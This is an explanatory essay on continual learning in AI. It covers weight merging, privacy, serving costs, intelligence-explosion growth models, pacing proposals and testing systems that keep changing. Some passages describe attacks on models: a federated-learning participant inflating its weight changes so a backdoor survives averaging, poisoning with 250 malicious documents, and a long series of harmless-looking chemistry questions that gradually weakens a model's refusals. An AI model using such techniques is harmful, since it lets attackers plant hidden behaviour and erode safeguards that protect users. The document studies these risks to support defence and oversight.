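Averaging works less well when the copies have very different experiences. In 2018 Yue Zhao and colleagues found that federated learning lost up to 55 per cent of its accuracy when each device had examples of only one category. Giving every device a small set of shared examples recovered much of the loss. Similarly, copies that each do a different job might need some shared practice.

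Developers can also merge models after longer periods of separate training. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several versions of an image classifier, which had all started from the same pretrained model and learned the same task. The merged model was more accurate than the best single version. To combine different tasks, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues added up the weight changes that each task had produced.

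Neither averaging nor adding the copies' weight changes is a reliable way to combine what they learned from many different jobs. If one copy in a hundred learned its job by raising a weight by 2, and the others left that weight alone, the average change is 0.02. Adding the changes preserves the 2, but if another copy learned a different job by lowering the same weight by 2, the two changes cancel and the model may lose both skills. Prateek Yadav and colleagues reduced such conflicts in 2023 by discarding small changes and keeping only those that agreed with the dominant direction for each weight. Their merged models still generally did worse than a model trained on all the tasks together.

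Separate copies may also store the same knowledge in different ways. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct result is four times the input. One copy has weights of 1 and 4, and the other has 4 and 1. Both give the correct result, but their average has two weights of 2.5 and multiplies the input by 6.25. Researchers can sometimes match up corresponding parts of two networks before averaging them, but this gets harder as the networks learn different things.

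Merging is therefore more promising for copies that combine small changes often than for copies that learn separately for a year. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, has explored continuously merging very small adapters so that feedback takes effect immediately. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel accepts that pooling many users' weights may be harder than updating one user's, but expects researchers to solve this eventually.

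### Private and poisoned experience

Sending weight changes instead of raw data gives only limited protection against leaks between users. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from the gradients a network had calculated from them.

Differential privacy offers stronger protection by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the model and adding random noise. But it also prevents the model from learning a useful lesson that only one person has taught it. Better sample efficiency makes this conflict worse, because a system that can learn a new technique from one example can also learn a trade secret from one.

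Some users may teach the model bad lessons on purpose. Patel asks how developers would stop them from inserting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. In 2018 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one participant in federated learning could insert a backdoor in a single round, by making its weight changes large enough to survive the averaging. Developers can limit the size of each contribution, but an attacker can spread the changes over many accounts. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to insert a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model or its training data. This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful ones may take more documents.

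### The cost of personal weights

Giving each user separate weights would keep one person's secrets and sabotage from reaching other users, but Patel estimates that serving one person at a time with their own full set of weights could be more than 100 times less efficient than serving a shared model.

Chips generate text more efficiently for many users at once than for one, because reading a weight from memory takes much longer than calculating with it. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 299 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight takes up one byte and the chip is generating text for one user, it uses each weight once and then waits for the next, so it uses less than 1 per cent of its calculating capacity. With hundreds of users, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Models that use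 only some of their weights for each token need even more simultaneous users, and Patel puts the efficient number at over 2,400 for DeepSeek's V3.

A separate version of a model could be efficient to run for a large company with enough employees and agents using it, or for one person running thousands of copies with the same weights on the same problem. For everyone else, adapters are cheaper, because a chip can share the main weights across all users and add a small change for each. Doubleword's *Behind the Stack, Ep 3* describes adapters of less than 100 megabytes that load in under 70 milliseconds, which lets one chip serve dozens or hundreds of versions of a model.

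Adapters solve the cost problem only if they can store what a user needs the model to learn. If years of experience in a job require changes throughout the network, as Byrnes's account of learning suggests, each copy would need its own full set of weights. A million brain-like copies that learned separately could then be far more expensive to run on current chips than a million identical ones. Chips that keep the weights next to the circuits that use them, as the brain does, would reduce this cost.

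## What learning speed implies for the pace of AI progress

Most models of takeoff focus on how fast AI could do the research that improves AI, and many leave out the time each new system needs to learn. Including that time makes the fastest scenarios much slower, but progress can still accelerate.

### Adding training time to a growth model

Several recent models adapt an equation that economists use for technological progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, gives it as

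d*A*/d*t* = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software (how much work it gets out of each chip), *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, software has to become 32 times as efficient (five doublings) before the pace of progress doubles.

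In this equation a better algorithm helps as soon as someone discovers it, but in practice a developer often has to train a new model to benefit. Tom Davidson estimated how much this matters in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. His median estimate is that, without retraining, the pace doubles after about five software doublings, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

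When retraining time is included, the pace of progress doubles after six software doublings instead of five. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also train each model in half the time, which they can do by using one doubling of efficiency to shorten the training run instead of making the model smarter.

If the first doubling takes a month and each later one is shorter by a constant ratio, the time until software efficiency becomes infinite is

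1 / (1 − 2^(−1/N)) months

where *N* is the number of doublings needed to double the pace. With *N* at 5 this is 7.7 months, and with *N* at 6 it is 9.2, or 19 per cent longer. Davidson's own figure is about 20 per cent. The effect is larger when progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. Going from *N* = 1 to *N* = 2 lengthens the period from 2 months to 3.4. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so these dates only mark the point by which some other limit must have taken over.

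This analysis assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, and that they can split the work across enough chips. If a shorter run leaves too little time for the updates that must happen one after another, retraining would slow progress by much more.

### A sudden start

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The first such AI has trained for 100 days and used 10²⁹ operations. From then on, half of the same computing power searches for better algorithms and half continues the training, so that

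effective training added per day = operations per day × software efficiency

Software efficiency quadruples in the first 60 days, averaging about twice its starting level. Training uses half the chips and performs 5 × 10²⁶ operations a day, so it adds the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁸ operations over the period. This raises the total only from 1 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹, because the original 100 days of training still make up most of it. By day 200 the total is 1.3 × 10³⁰ according to the note's table, though the text beside it gives a much higher figure.

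The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also starts from a much faster rate of progress than the others. Davidson concludes that, without very extreme assumptions, the acceleration would take more than 10 months if the first run lasted 100 days and more than 7 months if it lasted 30 days.

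Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time in the spreadsheet, compared with adding a fifth in the simpler analysis. This is because the spreadsheet starts with software progress already about ten times faster than in early 2025, but with training runs that have not become any shorter. Training time slows research more when AI takes it over more suddenly.

Some improvements take effect without retraining, including better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. Davidson left these out and thinks large gains from them could allow a much faster takeoff.

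The spreadsheet also favors developers by assuming that they never discard a network. Each day's training adds to everything the system learned before, even after the algorithm has changed. This is closer to online learning than to retraining from random weights. Online learning alone would therefore not remove the delay, because a system with a better learning rule still needs time to learn with it. A brain-like AGI that trained in two weeks, as Byrnes expects, would face a much smaller delay, which fits his estimate of zero to two years for the whole takeoff.

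### How long each round takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats self-improvement as a series of rounds. In each round, an AI system helps produce a better system, which starts the next round. The paper calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round takes three months and doubles the system's ability, ability grows 16-fold in a year and 256-fold in two. If each round instead squares ability, a system that starts at 2 reaches 65,536 after a year and about 4 billion after 15 months. Even then, ability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before it.

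The result changes if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds six months. Infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Even if each round added only one point of ability, the system would pass any given level within six months.

| Rounds completed | Every round takes 3 months | Round *n* takes 3/*n* months | Each round takes half as long as the last |
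|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 8.8 months | just under 6 months |
| 100 | 25 years | 15.6 months | just under 6 months |
| 10,000 | 2,500 years | 29.4 months | just under 6 months |

In the middle column, the rounds shrink towards zero so slowly that their total length grows without limit, so ability does not become infinite by any fixed date.

A graph of ability therefore approaches a vertical line only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up to an unlimited amount.

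In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a way for each round of AI progress to take less time than the last. If AIs did the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would make them work twice as fast. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so an infinite number would fit into four years. But each doubling has needed more labour and money than the last, and a chip factory takes time to build.

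According to the paper, it is very unlikely that any real generation time could fall to zero. If rounds stopped shrinking at one day, a system that doubled its ability each round would keep doubling it every day, which is very fast exponential growth. In the paper's preferred picture, progress moves from exponential growth at human speed to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and later levels off.

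This is a useful correction to models that treat improvement as continuous, but it is only limited reassurance, because a company could make ten years of ordinary progress in one year without the rate of progress ever becoming infinite.

### Whether online learning shortens the rounds

Online learning can replace periodic retraining, which is one slow part of each round of AI improvement. A company that retrains its model twice a year waits months for new experience to affect the model, while Cursor updates its model about every five hours.

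The generation time covers everything needed to make AI better at improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples of rounds that last seconds (an agent rewriting the software that runs it), months (designing a better pretraining method), and decades (replacing the technology that prints chips). The fast rounds change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out unless the slow rounds continue too. Updating weights every few hours changes more of the system than rewriting an agent's instructions, but it doesn't produce a new architecture or a new chip.

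The gains from learning also have to continue. On an exponential learning curve, they level off at a ceiling no matter how often the system updates, and on a power law, each further doubling of speed takes more practice. Learning can accelerate itself only if the system learns things that make it a faster learner or a better designer of learners.

A brain-like AGI might learn to learn faster to some extent, as young children seem to. That would shorten its rounds of learning without anyone redesigning it. But when a lesson depends on results from the outside world, the round would still take at least as long as those results take to arrive.

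### Inside one company or across the economy

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, online learning arrives early. By the beginning of 2027 the leading company's model is in almost continuous reinforcement learning, with its weights changing every day. The company then finds a more efficient way for models to learn from solutions to hard tasks that take a lot of compute to produce. By late 2027 people speak of all the copies of a model called Agent-4 as a single collective. The learning happens mostly inside one company, where AI systems also do the research, so online learning and automated research strengthen each other.

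In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

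No leading developer has announced a general model whose weights change daily. Unless Anthropic uses one privately, AI can speed up AI research considerably without daily weight updates. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't check how the analysis treated training time.

Adding more AI researchers may eventually stop helping. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour and computing power or the ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. If a company could run a million AI researchers but coordinate only ten thousand, the rest would add little. Until now the ability to coordinate has usually grown fast enough, but it might not keep up with a sudden increase in AI labour.

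Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model learn jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learn. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he says this would help the leading model extend its lead, because a better model would attract more customers with harder work, and their feedback would improve it further. Customers would also find it hard to switch models, because it would be like losing an employee with months of experience and starting over with a new hire.

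If models learned mainly from customers, developers would have a strong reason to release their best models early. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months in 2026 before releasing it to the public. If models had been learning this way, a competitor that released a slightly worse model at the start of those months could have overtaken Mythos by the end.

This kind of takeoff would be easier to see than the one in *AI 2027*, since it depends on millions of customers. It would probably also be slower, because companies have to adopt the model and many kinds of work produce results only after months. Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that it might take another 5 to 10 years for models to learn as well as people do.

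Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep and creative ability in narrow skills that developers choose before release. Continual learning during use might also be shallow, only helping a model adapt to a particular workplace. That could be worth a lot of money and put many people out of work without making AI much more dangerous. The larger change would come if AI systems could choose new skills and train themselves in them through reinforcement learning.

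Existing systems support the distinction. Cursor's live training keeps adapting a model to its users but brings only small gains. TTT-Discover makes discoveries, but it starts afresh on each problem a researcher gives it. No published system combines continual adaptation with discovery.

One reader of Nesov's argument objected that even ordinary continual learning would let agents work on much longer projects, which is a step towards dangerous abilities. The objection is fair, because an agent that remembers why last month's experiments failed is more useful for AI research even if it has learned no new skill. Nesov limits his claim to the years up to about 2028, after which he expects more computing power to allow new methods.

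### What a six-week delay achieves

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to work on safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

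This is because research and development continue during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. A simple calculation, separate from Lifland's model, shows how this can make up for most of a delay. If new runs progress ten times as fast with each year of research, a run that starts 42 days later progresses about 1.3 times as fast. A run planned to last 158 days, the best length at that rate of improvement, then needs only 121 days to reach the same point, so it finishes five days late instead of 42. A shorter run has less time to catch up, and one planned for 100 days would finish 19 days late.

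Both calculations depend on research continuing at its normal speed. If further research required the new model, the delay would slow progress more.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed waiting periods, during which a company would not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggested that a law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

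A waiting period delays progress more than postponing a single run would, because it applies in every round. If each round has to begin with a newly released model, the waiting period also sets a minimum time per round. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. A graph of ability over time could then never approach a vertical line, although each round might still bring a large gain.

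In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so six such waits would add up to 84 days.

Online learning would make such a rule harder to apply. If a model's weights change every day, regulators have to decide which changes make it a new model. They could require that research use only versions at least 14 days old, but the company would already have a version with two more weeks of learning. If they exempted small updates, a company could make many of them and end up with a much more capable model. Lifland's estimates for the longer period generously assume that it covers every incremental improvement.

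### Forecasts of when learning in use will arrive

Experts disagree widely about the timing. In a 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, ten people responded, and one of them asked to keep the answers private. Five of the seven who answered one question gave less than a 50 per cent chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and three of them gave less than 30 per cent. Four of six gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the first transformative AI would learn continually. ("Transformative" meant able to do the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.)

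On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. With six or seven answers per question, one person changing sides would shift the result by about 15 points, so the survey is very weak evidence about the field as a whole. It is better evidence that well-informed people disagree. Some of the disagreement was about definitions. For example, one respondent who gave 40 per cent for widespread use would have given 65 per cent for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security.

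Earlier forecasts were just as far apart. In June 2025, Patel's median date for AI that could learn any white-collar job as well as a person was 2032. The median for Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the necessary research. That October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to fix a set of problems including continual learning. In December, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026. The main chatbots still appear to use fixed weights between releases, so Douglas was right only if notes and long context count as a solution.

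Kokotajlo's argument has become stronger since then, because AI now does a substantial part of the research at leading companies. It also makes the order of events uncertain, since fast research might come first and produce human-like learning.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities that a model learns later. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking skill, the danger threshold is 50, and the model improves by two points a week in use. It passes the test on the day of release and reaches the threshold five weeks later. Inspections every 13 weeks would catch this eight weeks late, and inspections every four weeks, three weeks late. Patel recommends monthly or quarterly inspections for this reason, and opposes committing now to rules that depend on a single moment of release.

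*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes testing the paths along which a system might develop. It considers systems that adapt through the current conversation, stored notes or changes to their weights. In all three cases, initially identical copies can diverge as they interact with different users.

Harmful changes can happen without a malicious user. A coding assistant that works with a security researcher may become skilled at breaking into computers as a side effect of learning its legitimate job. Training one habit can also change others. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an example in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. An attacker could also steer the model's learning on purpose, for instance by asking a long series of harmless-looking chemistry questions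 that gradually weaken its refusals.

The first proposal is a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of a system learn from simulated users over many sessions. Evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals to test each copy's abilities and habits. This would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. The second proposal is a monitor trained on records from the sandbox. It would use a system's present state and next experiences to predict how its behaviour will change, so that the developer could step in early.

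Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two reasons this might fail. Learning could be chaotic, with tiny differences growing into large ones. If a difference of one part in a million doubled every session, it would dominate after about 20 sessions, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions. A system might also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox might reveal only the harmless ones. Sandbox tests could therefore prove that the danger exists with a single bad example, but could not rule it out however many good examples they produced.

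They suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. A developer could choose update rules that make small differences shrink, limit how much experience a system gains between tests, and have a monitor stop or reverse the learning when behaviour becomes unpredictable. The first two would probably also slow learning, which makes them unattractive to companies competing on how quickly their models improve.

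The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well either tool would work. It is also unclear how well methods for making models safe would work on models that keep learning. Stephanie Chan points out in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many of these methods, including training on human feedback, assume a single model that does not change.

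To learn in advance what a system will be like after a year with customers, evaluators must give it a year's worth of experience in a sandbox in much less time. They can do this for coding, where a program returns results within minutes. For work whose results take months, they would have to simulate the results, and the system might learn something different from what it would learn from real ones.
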